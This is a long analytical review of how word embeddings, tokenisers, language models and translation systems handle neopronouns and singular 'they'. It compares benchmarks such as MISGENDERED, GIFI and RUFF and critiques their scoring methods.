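A weak word vector can look unbiased. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, "nurse" scores 0.62 with "man" and 0.75 with "woman", which reflects a familiar stereotype. "Nonbinary" scores 0.13 with "nurse" and 0.04 with "doctor". A test for occupational stereotypes would find little bias in these two scores, but only because the vector barely connects "nonbinary" with people who have jobs.

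Dev and colleagues found a different bias, in which words such as "male" and "female" were closer to pleasant adjectives than words such as "transman" and "genderqueer" were. The difference scored 0.916 on a standard test where 0 means no difference. The researchers relied partly on nouns and adjectives for this comparison because the neopronouns' vectors were too poor to use.

### How a tokeniser breaks up "xem"

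Newer language models have vectors only for a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build that vocabulary, starts from single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text into a new unit.

Take an invented sample that contains "her" 50 times, "the" 40 times, "them" 30 times, "gem" 20 times and "xem" once:

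| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 120 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 70 | the |
| 3 | he + r | 50 | her |
| 4 | the + m | 30 | them |
| 5 | e + m | 21 | em |
| 6 | g + em | 20 | gem |

After six merges, "her" and "them" are single tokens, while "xem" is "x" followed by "em". A seventh merge would join those two pieces, but developers fix the number of merges in advance, usually at tens of thousands. In a real sample, more frequent pairs use up all the merges before a rare pronoun becomes a single token. Tokenisers in use keep "her" and "his" whole but split "xir", "zyr", "eir" and "faer" in two.

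When a neopronoun is split into pieces, the model has to build it from parts that occur mostly in other words. "Em" occurs in "gem" and many other words, so it doesn't indicate a person. To write "xem", the model also has to produce "x" first, at a point in the sentence where its training data nearly always has "her", "him" or "them". *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) also identifies splitting as a reason that models represent neopronouns poorly.

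Neopronouns are rare in training text, so tokenizers split them into pieces and models see few examples of them. A low score could come from either problem or both. To test the effect of splitting, researchers in 2024 gave a neopronoun its own token and trained models on the same text as before. The models used the pronoun correctly more often, so splitting does contribute to the errors.

Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because some split pronouns do better than unsplit ones. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven language models on two German neopronouns, *xier* and *en*. The first sentence of each test introduced someone with a pronoun, and zero to five sentences about another person followed. The model then chose among four pronouns for the first person. The models chose correctly 67% of the time for *xier*, about as often as for *er* ("he", 67%) and *sie* ("she",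 63%), but only 23% of the time for *en*.

"En" and "xier" are both rare as pronouns. But "en" is also one of the most common endings in German, so it is almost certainly a single token that the model strongly associates with that use, while "xier" looks like nothing else in the language. The scoring method may also have raised the score for "xier" a little, because Mewes and colleagues averaged the probability over a word's tokens, and the later tokens of an unusual word are often easy to predict from the first.

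The same models hardly ever chose either neopronoun when the text had not already used it, even after a gender-neutral noun such as *Tierarzt\*in* ("vet"). So they could copy *xier* from the text but had not learned which nouns it goes with.

### BERT's score of zero

Dev and colleagues also tested BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. They put 919 names with little or no link to one gender into sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment. ___ was feeling sick." The possessive in the first sentence shows which pronoun belongs in the gap. BERT's top answer was right 86.1% of the time for "he", 78.5% for "she", 52.1% for "they" and 0% for both "xe" and "ze".

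The two zeros follow from the test itself. BERT's tokeniser splits a word that is not in its vocabulary into shorter pieces that are. The vocabulary has no entry for "xe" or "ze", so each becomes at least two tokens. The gap holds exactly one token, so BERT could not have answered with either pronoun, however well it understood them.

Dev and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing vocabulary entries. The zero shows that "xe" was too rare to get an entry, but it doesn't measure how BERT would treat "xe" if it could produce the word. The same limit affects their estimate that BERT gives "they" a probability of 11%, and "xe" about 0.002%, as the subject of sentences about 180 occupations.

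A fairer method puts each candidate pronoun into the sentence and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the resulting sentences, so a pronoun can have any number of tokens. Hossain and colleagues did this with most of their models, and accuracy on neopronouns still averaged only 7.7%, slightly worse than guessing. BERT was not among those models, but their result makes it unlikely that BERT would have done well on a fairer test.

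The number of pieces did not determine the scores there either. Scores were lowest for short subject forms such as "xe" (3.2%) and highest for reflexives such as "xemself" (12.5%), which are longer and rarer. The predictable ending "-self" may have made the reflexives easier.

### "They" is common but mostly plural

Token splitting and rarity don't explain BERT's errors on "they", which is a single token and about as frequent in Wikipedia as "she". BERT still got "she" right 78.5% of the time and "they" only 52.1%.

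Part of that gap comes from the wording of the test sentences. One of the four situations in the test puts the blank before "was", and "they was" is ungrammatical in standard English. If the four situations carry equal weight and BERT always avoided "they was", the highest possible score for "they" was 75%, and the overall score of 52.1% works out to about 69% in the other three situations. That is still below the score for "she", but by much less.

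Models still have difficulty with singular "they" because the many examples of "they" in their training data are mostly plural. In another experiment, Dev and colleagues hid the pronoun in passages from Wikipedia and trained two BERT classifiers to judge whether it was singular or plural. One learned to distinguish plural "they" from "he", and the other learned to distinguish plural "they" from personal singular "they", using examples from the Nonbinary Wiki. On new passages with plural "they", the first was right 83.3% of the time and the second 67.7%.

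So BERT distinguishes singular "they" from plural "they" less accurately than it distinguishes plural "they" from "he". The second classifier did worse even though its singular and plural examples came from different websites, which could have given it extra clues. But the test passages were all plural, so a classifier that always answered "plural" would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore does not show how often BERT recognises the singular use.

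If models fail on "they" because it has a competing meaning, and on neopronouns because they know too little about them, larger models should improve more on "they". Some results from Hossain and colleagues fit this. In Meta's OPT family, accuracy on "they" rose from 21.2% for the smallest model to 94.2% for the largest, but the largest scored only 11.9% on neopronouns. LLaMA-7B scored 92.5% on "they" and 16.5% on neopronouns. However, a general preference for "they" could have inflated the high scores, and in the BLOOM family, accuracy on "they" fell slightly with size.

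### Can a pronoun list ever be complete?

Training on more text about people who use "xe" would help with "xe", but Lauscher and colleagues argue that it can't solve the problem in general, because people keep making new pronouns. They searched Reddit and, after removing the usual pronouns, found 9,075 different words ending in "-self" or "-selves". Many were not pronouns, such as the Buddhist term "non-self". The vast majority of the words, including real pronouns like "peachself", appeared only once. People also make pronouns from numbers, emojis and their own names, as in *John/Johnself*. Training data can't contain many examples of a pronoun that one person has just invented.

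Treating pronouns as an open class means that software has to handle a new pronoun as it handles a new noun, by working out its role from the sentence or from what someone has said about it. Lauscher and colleagues turn this into five requirements: a system should not assume anyone's pronouns, and it should handle existing neopronouns, accept new ones at any time, allow for people who use several sets or change them, and let users state their own. The 39 adults in their survey, most of them non-binary, gave each requirement an average rating of 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5. The survey reached them through LGBTQIA+ networks, so the ratings reflect what affected people want rather than what speakers in general accept.

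The linguistic claim is weaker than the practical one. Much of the Reddit discussion is about the newest pronouns and doesn't use them, and some of it mocks them. In a doctoral thesis, Callaway (2022) found that people also have more trouble processing and producing neopronouns, while singular "they" was as easy to process as "he" and "she". But a program needs to handle someone's pronoun even if few people use it.

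Lauscher and colleagues also measured how much a coreference system depends on the exact pronouns in its training data. They replaced every pronoun in the OntoNotes test documents, even "I" and "you", using one placeholder for personal pronouns and another for possessives. The system's F1 score fell from 80.6 to 59.4. When they also replaced the pronouns in the training documents, the score was 76.4.

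The placeholders remove the same information both times, including gender and number. Losing that information therefore accounts for about 4 points of the drop, and the other 17 came from the forms being absent from training. Cao and Daumé's experiment with "ze" and "xey" could not separate these two effects. This experiment used a different system and different texts, but it suggests that unfamiliarity was the larger effect.

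### Learning one person's pronouns

People can learn to use "xe" for a friend without hearing thousands of examples. Jacobs and Grobol (2025) propose a mathematical model of this learning in *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition*. In their model, each speaker has general expectations about pronouns, based on everything they have heard, and separate expectations about each person they talk about. Every pronoun they hear for someone updates their expectations for that person. A speaker's community influences the general expectations, so someone with many friends who use neopronouns is more open to them from the start.

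The model belongs to a family whose basic rule fits on one line. If a speaker has heard n pronouns for Robin, and n_k of them were the pronoun k, the probability that the speaker expects k next is

P(k) = (n_k + α × p_k) ÷ (n + α)

Here p_k is the speaker's general expectation of k, and α is how firmly they hold to it. Suppose two speakers start with a 1 in 1,000 expectation of "xe" and then hear it three times for Robin. A flexible speaker with α = 2 will then use "xe" for Robin with probability (3 + 0.002) ÷ 5, or 60%. For a rigid speaker with α = 100, the probability is only (3 + 0.1) ÷ 103, or 3%.

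Jacobs and Grobol attach pronouns directly to people rather than inferring them from a name, appearance or assumed gender. A person called Robin can have several pronouns in different proportions, and adding a new pronoun only requires a new entry. GloVe has no record of Robin, only of which words tend to occur near "xe". A larger language model can infer Robin's pronoun from its input text, but its training still biases it towards "he", "she" or "they".

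Callaway's results partly fit the proposal. Participants who were more familiar with non-binary people and their pronouns produced gender-neutral pronouns correctly more often, but familiarity did not make the pronouns easier to process. Jacobs and Grobol report no experiment. Their model describes how speakers choose a pronoun, not how a listener or a coreference system works out who "xe" refers to. It also gives no special weight to what Robin says about Robin's own pronouns, so a colleague's repeated mistakes could outweigh it.

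## Do large language models still misresolve these pronouns?

In a coreference benchmark, a system reads a pronoun and has to work out who it refers to. In most tests of large language models, the text instead gives a person's pronouns, and the model has to write the correct one.

A good score on filling in missing pronouns is weak evidence that a model can resolve them, and vice versa. If a text states that Aamari's pronouns are "xe/xem/xyr" and then leaves a gap in a sentence about Aamari, a model can fill the gap by copying from the list. It never has to decide who "xe" is, because Aamari is the only person in the text. A model can also connect "xe" with Aamari and still fail the test by writing the more common "she". In WinoPron, the largest FLAN-T5 models resolved "xe" almost as well as "he" in sentences about two people, at a time when most language models could hardly write "xe".

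The two tasks become more alike when the text mentions a second person who uses different pronouns, because the model then has to track which person each pronoun refers to.

### The 2023 baseline

Hossain and colleagues built MISGENDERED from 50 sentence templates, ten for each of the five pronoun forms. They combined the templates with 500 American first names, 11 sets of pronouns and 14 ways of stating those pronouns, which gave about 3.8 million test cases. The 19 models they tested came out between 2019 and early 2023. The largest had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). None had the extra training in following instructions that chatbots get.

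Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' average accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. (*Do They Understand Them?*, a 2025 update of the test, quotes 31% for "they".)

Even the 75.9% depended heavily on names. When the stated pronoun was "he", the models got 92.1% of cases right with men's names and 34.7% with women's. For "she", they got 91.4% right with women's names and 44.2% with men's. The models usually got the pronoun wrong when it didn't match the gender associated with the name, even though the text stated it. For "they", the models did best with unisex names, at 38.3%.

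Accuracy also depended on how the pronouns were stated. For "they", it was 40.9% when the pronouns followed the name in brackets, as in "Aamari (they/them)", but 27.4% when a separate sentence stated them. For neopronouns, accuracy was higher with the separate sentence (9.5%) than with brackets (5.9%).

Hossain and colleagues also gave three of the models worked examples. With 20 examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7%, but its accuracy on "they" fell from 92.5% to 80.7%. With only four examples, its accuracy on "they" was 61.4%. These drops support the suspicion that its high initial score on "they" came partly from a general preference for that pronoun.

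### The 2025 update

The updated test, MISGENDERED+, covered five models available in July 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Scores for "he" and "she" are averaged together, as are scores for the eight neopronouns.

| Model | "He", "she" | "They" | Neopronouns | "He", "she", with examples | "They", with examples | Neopronouns, with examples |
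|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 94.6 | 99.4 | 97.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92.2 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 87.7 | 96.3 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.9 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 82.7 | 98.4 | 94.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.4 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 80.8 | 99.7 | 89.1 |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet did not show the old gap in accuracy between neopronouns and "he" and "she". Both used a stated neopronoun correctly at least 96% of the time, and Claude did worse on "he" and "she" than on neopronouns.

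The two Qwen models still had a gap, partly because their accuracy varied with the pronoun's grammatical form. Averaged over all 11 pronouns, Qwen-Turbo was right on 91.2% of subject forms such as "xe" but only 34.2% of forms such as "xyrs" and "hers".

DeepSeek-V3 got only 21.0% right when the stated pronoun was "he", which it must have recognised. This is more likely because it misunderstood what kind of answer the prompt called for than because, as *Do They Understand Them?* suggests, it had less English in its training data. A few examples raised its score on "he" to 77.9%, and copying "he" from the previous sentence takes very little English. Its low score on neopronouns without examples is therefore poor evidence of bias.

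The rise from 7.7% to about 97% also somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the method changed. Hossain and colleagues compared probabilities, while the 2025 models wrote out their answers. MISGENDERED had been public for two years by then, so the newer models may have seen it in training. Much of the improvement came early. *Do They Understand Them?* reports that the March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored around 75% on the less common pronouns.

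### Guessing gender from a pronoun

MISGENDERED+ also includes a reverse task, in which the model reads two short sentences, such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often", and chooses whether the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. Of the 19,800 test cases, 1,800 use "he", 1,800 use "she" and the rest count as neopronouns. There is no separate score for "they".

| Model | "He" → male | "She" → female | Neopronoun → non-binary |
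|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.0% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.7% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 90.7% | 77.4% | 87.8% |

Most of the errors came from names. When someone with a woman's name used "he", Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 41.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 answered "non-binary" for 99.5% of people with women's names who used a neopronoun, but for only 70.1% of those with men's names.

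Some of these answers may not be mistakes, because pronouns don't reveal gender. If Claude answered "non-binary" for an Abigail who uses "he", the test counted that as an error, though the guess is reasonable. The published scores don't show how often Claude chose "non-binary" and how often "female". The task is also a weak test of coreference, because each text mentions just one person.

### Which pronouns do models write instead?

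Ordinary writing rarely lists a person's pronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* tested 22 models on a more natural task, in which the prompt uses a pronoun for someone and the model continues the text. One prompt reads "Sophia is a writer and vi gained some fame for vis debut novel, and". The researchers tested most of the commercial models between July and September 2024, and Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 in May 2025.

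The index itself is an average of seven scores, most of which measure other things, such as whether a change of pronoun alters the tone of the output. The score for pronoun use is also hard to interpret:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + s ÷ m)

Here m is a model's average accuracy over the 11 pronouns, and s is the standard deviation of its accuracy across them. A model with only 20% accuracy on every pronoun would have an s of 0 and a perfect score of 1.

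The plain accuracies are more useful. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 75%, GPT-4o 73% and GPT-4 65%, compared with 22% for GPT-2, from 2019. The best models were right more than 90% of the time on "he", "she" and "they", so neopronouns account for most of their errors. Even if Claude 4 Sonnet had been perfect on those three common pronouns, its average of 75% would require about 66% on the other eight: (11 × 75 − 3 × 100) ÷ 8. For GPT-4o the figure is about 63%. The claim in the paper's error analysis that even the most advanced models rarely exceed 50% on neopronouns therefore can't be true of these two.

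That still leaves a large gap between these results and the 97% or 98% that the same two models reached on neopronouns in MISGENDERED+. Several differences between the tests could explain it:

- A GIFI prompt shows only one or two forms of the pronoun, so the model has to know or guess the others.
- GIFI counts a continuation without any pronoun as a failure. Given a prompt about an auditor who will read a book "by emself", GPT-4o wrote that the auditor would "provide feedback independently". This misgenders nobody, but it scored zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro did poorly largely because almost half its continuations contained no pronoun.
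- GIFI counts every pronoun in the continuation, so a correct "they" for the writer's readers could lower the score.

When models replaced a neopronoun, they mostly wrote "he" or "she". GPT-2, for example, continued the text about Sophia with "her words". "Xe" and "ze" tended to become "she", while "ae", "co" and "thon" tended to become "he". Some models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, used "they" fairly often, and Gemini 1.5 Flash used it most. "They" is still wrong for someone who uses "vi", but it doesn't call that person a man or a woman.

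Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes changed pronouns that were already correct. In a prompt about a Sophia "best known for his book", it changed "his" to "her". This error and its score of 41.7% on women's names with "he" suggest that a name could still override the pronoun in the text, even in one of the best models of mid-2025. The same error would affect a trans man who has kept the name Sophia.

No model produced a neopronoun when the prompt contained no pronoun. After sentences such as "My friend is a doctor", Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" in 72% of cases, "he" in 26% and "they" in 2%.

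One part of GIFI comes closer to testing comprehension. It uses 100 arithmetic word problems that each name one person, and each problem appears in 11 versions with different pronouns. The strongest models' accuracy hardly depended on the pronoun. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both averaged 92%, and Gemini solved more than 80 of the problems in all 11 versions. DeepSeek V3's result also makes it even less likely that weak English explains its 21% on "he" in MISGENDERED+. Several models, though, solved some problems with "he", "she" or "they" but with none of the neopronouns.

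The problems don't require much coreference resolution, since "xe" can refer to only one person. The automatic rewriting also introduced some errors. In one problem, Jack buys books and then "vi sells vir back". DeepSeek R1, which the researchers left out of the main comparison, wrote at length about whether "vi" was a person, a pronoun or a typing error. The wording was confusing, because "vir" seems to have replaced the "them" that referred to the books.

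### Adding a second person

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that a model can't reliably pass by copying the last pronoun in the text. Its dataset, RUFF, uses "he", "she", "they" and "xe", and refers to people by occupation instead of by name. In one text, an accountant has just eaten a big meal, "so her stomach was full". The next sentence about the accountant has a gap where "her" belongs.

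Up to five sentences about another person can separate the two sentences about the accountant, as in the German test by Mewes and colleagues. If the text adds that a taxpayer was late because his train broke down, the most recent pronoun is "his", and a model that repeats it gives the accountant the taxpayer's pronoun. To produce "her", the model has to connect the two mentions of the accountant and reuse the pronoun from the first. This task is much closer to coreference resolution than filling a gap from a list is.

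Even the largest models in the study failed to do this reliably once the text contained one sentence about someone else. Models such as BERT, which read the text on both sides of a gap, did better than models that write from left to right, as chatbots do. The researchers doubt that even the better scores show reasoning in the human sense.

RUFF therefore suggests that the near-perfect scores on MISGENDERED+ may be partly due to each text in that test being about only one person. But the RUFF results date from early 2024, before GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet were released, so they don't show how those two models would perform when a text mentions a second person.

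*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses RUFF to look for the processes inside a model that determine which pronoun it writes. The study compares texts that mention no other person with texts that include one sentence about another person, because adding the first such sentence affects performance the most. It covers only "he", "she" and "they", which are single tokens, so it can't show whether models handle "xe" by the same processes.

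### "He" as the default in English and German

A model also assigns probabilities to different pronouns for a person when the text doesn't give one. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, measured these probabilities by adapting an experiment on French readers. In each pair of sentences, the first introduces someone with a masculine, feminine or neutral noun, as in "The athlete was waiting on the steps." The second refers back to that person, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to "he", "she" and "they" at that point. They tested six English models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and one German model.

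After "sportsman" or "sportswoman", Qwen2.5 favoured the matching pronoun. After a neutral noun such as "athlete", "he" was most probable, followed by "she" and then "they". On average, "they" was 88% less probable than "he".

"He" is not an error here, unlike a wrong answer in MISGENDERED, because an athlete may well use "he". The result shows a default that disadvantages people who use "they" whenever a text hasn't yet mentioned their pronoun. It fits the older finding that coreference systems often fail to link "they" to one person, but no model in the experiment had to resolve a pronoun.

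The same default appeared in the plural. After a neutral noun such as "athletes", "some of the men" was about three times as probable as "some of the women".

In German, the masculine default was stronger. German writers have several ways to include everyone in a plural noun, such as *Tierärzt\*innen* ("vets"), where the asterisk is meant to include non-binary people. Bartl and colleagues tested eight forms of ten nouns. The inclusive forms raised the probability of *Frauen* ("women") and *Personen* ("persons") as continuations compared with the masculine form, but the German model always gave *Männer* ("men") the highest probability, even after *Tierärztinnen* ("female vets").

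The results changed when the researchers let the models write the continuations themselves. In English, 63% of 630 continuations referred back to the people in the first sentence, and nearly all of those kept the gender of the noun. The German model had looked strongly biased under the earlier method, but it now showed much less masculine bias and mostly used neutral wording after inclusive nouns. It often just repeated the noun, which may explain the difference. The German sample was also small, with 160 continuations, and one researcher labelled them alone.

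### When two methods disagree

*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to measure misgendering. A probability-based test, like that of Hossain and colleagues, checks which pronoun makes a given sentence most likely. A generation-based test, like GIFI, lets the model write and then checks its pronouns.

They converted three datasets to work with both methods: MISGENDERED, the RUFF examples that mention only one person, and TANGO, whose prompts were the basis for GIFI's. They then tested six models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families, all released in 2023 or 2024, on "he", "she", "they" and "xe". The two methods produced conflicting results in 20.2% of cases overall and in 24.2% of cases with "xe".

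Agreement in about 80% of cases could be mostly chance. If a model passes 90% of cases by each method and the two results are unrelated, the methods will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. On MISGENDERED, when the models started writing at the gap, the correlations ranged from about −0.05 to 0.18, so passing a case by one method barely predicted passing it by the other. On TANGO, they ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, probably because the researchers had built the probability test from sentences the models had written.

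The automatic check of written text looked only at the first pronoun after the prompt and counted an output without pronouns as correct. Two of the researchers read 2,400 outputs and found cases where the check was wrong. Some texts began with the right pronoun and switched to the wrong one later. In others, the first pronoun referred to someone else or, in one case, to "things". On a sample that both researchers labelled, they agreed 96% of the time. For many models, the automatic check agreed with them less often.

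They also found problems that no count of pronouns can measure:

- Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the name or occupation. Llama 3.1 70B did this particularly with "xe", though it used the other pronouns correctly.
- Models added gendered words that the text gave no reason for. After a statement that Elizabeth's pronouns are "he/him/his", OLMo 2 7B wrote "Elizabeth is a girl".
- Some outputs used the wrong form of "xe" or treated it as a plural.
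- Models seemed to give everyone in a scene the same pronouns, so that a programmer who uses "xe" might have a boss who also uses "xe". The researchers noticed this pattern but did not count it.

Repeating a name is harmless in one sentence, and some people prefer it, but doing so over a whole page would treat a person who uses "xe" differently from everyone else. Subramonian and colleagues likewise caution that whether a gendered word misgenders someone depends on the person and the context.

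These findings weaken some of the earlier results more than others. The 7.7% from 2023 is based on the probabilities models assigned to pronouns, so it doesn't estimate how often they would have misgendered someone in writing. The same applies to RUFF and to the main experiment by Bartl and colleagues. MISGENDERED+ and GIFI both use written answers, but neither had people check for gendered words such as "girl", so a model could pass MISGENDERED+ and still call Elizabeth a girl.

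Percentage scores from different tests also aren't comparable. GIFI counts an output without pronouns as a failure, while the automatic check in *Agree to Disagree?* counts it as a success. A model that left out pronouns half the time and was otherwise perfect would score about 50% by the first rule and 100% by the second.

The broad pattern in older and smaller models is better established. Models did worst on neopronouns in MISGENDERED and GIFI, and the human readers of the 2,400 outputs found the same weakness. It is unclear how much of this weakness the leading models of 2025 had overcome, because the tests with the best scores were also the easiest.

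### Newer models

None of these scores comes from a model released in 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 4 Sonnet from May 2025. Newer models have replaced both and may do considerably better, as Claude 4 Sonnet did compared with the models of 2023.

*ProText*, published in March 2026, found that misgendering was still common when models rewrote longer texts about people who use "they". The rates were so high that the researchers left out neopronouns, because models "currently struggle even with the more major categories". The researchers also noticed informally that models sometimes confused the gender of other people in a text with that of the main person, which is the same kind of mistake that RUFF measures.

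MISGENDERED, GIFI and RUFF also leave out the hardest case for the older coreference systems, in which "they" could mean either one named person or a group. A model could score 100% on all three and still link "they" in "they were already dead" to the paramedics instead of Riley.

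## What does machine translation do with the same names and pronouns?

A French translation of "The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they were already dead" has to show whether "they" means Riley or the paramedics, because French uses different pronouns and verb forms for one person and for several. If the system correctly chooses Riley, it usually has to choose a gender too, because "dead" is *mort* for a man and *morte* for a woman.

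A wrong pronoun in a translation can have two causes. The system may have misresolved the pronoun in the source text, as a coreference system can. Or it may have interpreted the source correctly, but the target language has no ordinary word that suits the person. The output alone often doesn't show which cause is responsible, but some tests can separate them.

### Gender that the source leaves open

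*GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem in translation from English. Someone who had an accident says of the hospital, "I stayed there for a whole month." The sentence doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but in Italian "I stayed" is *sono rimasto* for a man and *sono rimasta* for a woman, so a system has to guess even if it resolves every pronoun correctly.

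The same thing happens when a system translates into English from a language that uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she". *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) gives a Finnish example in which a duke and duchess are on tour and *hän*, which could mean either of them, likes photography. Google Translate and GPT-4 both translated *hän* as "he", so the English version makes the duke the photographer. "They" would avoid specifying a gender, but many readers would take it to mean the couple.

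Some pronouns also lack a settled equivalent in other languages. French has *iel*, but German and Italian had no officially recognized gender-neutral pronoun in 2023. So it isn't obvious how to translate singular "they" into German, let alone "xe".

### Three commercial systems

Prompted partly by the 2021 survey by Dev and colleagues, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) tested how Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL handle such pronouns in *What about em?*. They took ten sentence templates about people in various occupations from WinoMT, a test described below, and wrote ten simpler ones about someone called Olivia or Liam. They filled the templates with "he", "she", "they", the neopronouns "xe" and "ey", the noun-based "vam", an emoji and the digit 0. The systems translated the resulting 164 sentences into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian, except that DeepL did not offer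 Farsi. This produced about 2,300 translations.

Native speakers judged whether each translation was grammatical and whether it kept the meaning, first ignoring the pronoun and then including it. They also recorded whether the system had omitted the pronoun, copied it unchanged or translated it. If the translation was an existing pronoun, they noted its number and gender.

Unfamiliar pronouns also made the rest of the translation worse. In French, 95% of the translations were grammatical when the English had "he" or "she", but only about 80% were when it had an emoji. In Italian, only half were grammatical when the English had "they". Ignoring the pronoun itself, 79% of the Farsi translations kept the meaning when the English had "he" or "she", compared with 45% when it had "vam". When the judges also considered the pronoun, translations of sentences with unfamiliar pronouns kept the meaning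 less often than those with "he" or "she", by up to 47 percentage points averaged over all five languages.

The systems translated "he" and "she" 89% of the time and "they" 90% of the time, and almost never copied them. They copied "xe", "ey" and "vam" about 58% of the time, the emoji 68% and the digit 74%. Copying isn't necessarily a mistake, since it keeps the person's own pronoun, but the systems often did it badly. These are some of their German translations:

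| English | German output | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The attendant [...] gave them flowers | *ihm* ("him") | Possible misgendering |
| so vam was happy | *Vam* | The capital letter makes it look like a name |
| Olivia found eir ring | *einen Eir-Ring* ("an Eir ring") | The pronoun becomes a type of ring |
| to steal eirs | *Eurren* | Not a German word |

In the second and third rows, the system seems to have treated the pronoun as a name or noun, just as a tagger might do with "Xe".

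When the systems translated "xe" or "ey", they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. They translated only about 40% of these neopronouns, so roughly a fifth of the sentences had a gendered pronoun in the translation. The results were worse for the emoji. When the systems translated it as an existing singular pronoun, that pronoun was masculine in 50% of cases and feminine in 23%.

"They" stayed neutral in 65% of cases where the output was an existing singular pronoun. This figure excludes plural translations, so it doesn't show how often the systems translated singular "they" as a plural. It also excludes Farsi, whose pronouns don't mark gender.

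Lauscher and colleagues also tested translation from Danish into English, using the Danish pronouns *han* ("he"), *hun* ("she") and the newer, gender-neutral *hen*. Singular "they" is a suitable English translation of *hen*, but none of the three systems ever used it. They translated *hen* as "he" about 72% of the time, probably because they had seen too little Danish text with *hen* to learn what it means and defaulted to the most common pronoun. The test used only 16 Danish sentences for each pronoun.

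### What do the people concerned want?

Lauscher and colleagues then asked people how a system should translate their own or their friends' pronouns. They recruited through LGBTQIA+ groups and a network for queer people in AI, and 44 people took part in the main survey (the paper's introduction says 49). Participants could choose more than one of four options:

- avoid pronouns in the translation
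- copy the original pronoun
- use a pronoun in the target language that is associated with the same identity
- list several possible pronouns.

The third option was the most popular, but there was no consensus, and many participants preferred solutions that don't express gender. The German speakers' own translations varied too. For "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", one repeated Liam's name, one wrote *die Person* ("the person"), and one used the neopronoun *dey*. Another wrote *und war deshalb froh* ("and was therefore happy"), which needs no pronoun.

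Some participants used a gendered pronoun in their native language and a neutral one in English, such as German *er* ("he") and English "they". If a German text calls such a person *er*, a system that writes "he" translates the sentence correctly but misgenders the person. Better coreference resolution can't prevent this, because the text doesn't include the person's English pronoun.

### Rewording or new endings?

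A translator who wants to avoid marking gender in a language like French or Italian has two main options. The first is neutral rewording, which uses only existing words. The Italian for "the professors" is *i professori*, which is masculine, but a translator can write *il corpo docente* ("the teaching body") instead. The second is to use new word endings. Some Italian writers replace the gendered ending with a schwa, the letter ə, so "the professor" becomes *lə professorə*, and the speaker in the hospital sentence could write *sono rimastə*.

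Applied to River Hale, the invented nurse who likes the ward and often stays late, the two options might look like this in French:

- Rewording: *River, qui fait partie du personnel infirmier, aime le service et reste souvent tard.* ("River, who is part of the nursing staff, likes the ward and often stays late.")
- New forms: *L'infirmier·ière aime le service, et iel reste souvent tard.*

Rewording is already common in official writing, and readers may not notice it. But it can be wordy and can change the meaning. Frenda and colleagues translate "such knowledgeable doctors" into Italian as knowledgeable medical staff (*personale medico*), which no longer refers to individual doctors. Rewording also doesn't show that River is non-binary. New forms can make non-binary people visible, which some of them want, but few texts use these forms and writers disagree about them. Some French writers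 put a full stop before the added ending, while others use a slash, a hyphen or a capital letter, and some prefer *al* or *ul* to *iel*.

A third practice, naming both the masculine and feminine forms as in *i professori e le professoresse*, includes women but leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

### French: misreading "they" or lacking a word for it?

In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) tested four language models on translation from English into French, looking mainly for new gender-inclusive forms. The models were Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). The dataset has 13 sentences for each of 62 occupations, with every sentence in male, female and inclusive versions, for a total of 2,418 sentence pairs.

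When asked only to translate, the models used inclusive forms such as *iel* in at most 5 of the 806 inclusive sentences. Jourdan and colleagues then added two instructions, one describing the model as free of gender bias and LGBTQIA+ friendly, and the other listing inclusive French forms. With both, the number rose to 86 for Llama 3.3, 49 for Gemma 2, 42 for Llama 3.1 and 2 for Mistral.

These counts make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Five of the 13 sentences for each occupation (310 of the 806 in total) contain no clue to gender in English, so an inclusive translation is only one of several valid ones. But even if all 86 of Llama 3.3's inclusive translations were among the other 496 sentences, it would have used an inclusive form in only 17% of them. The counts also include only particular new forms, so they miss neutral rewordings such as *personnel infirmier*.

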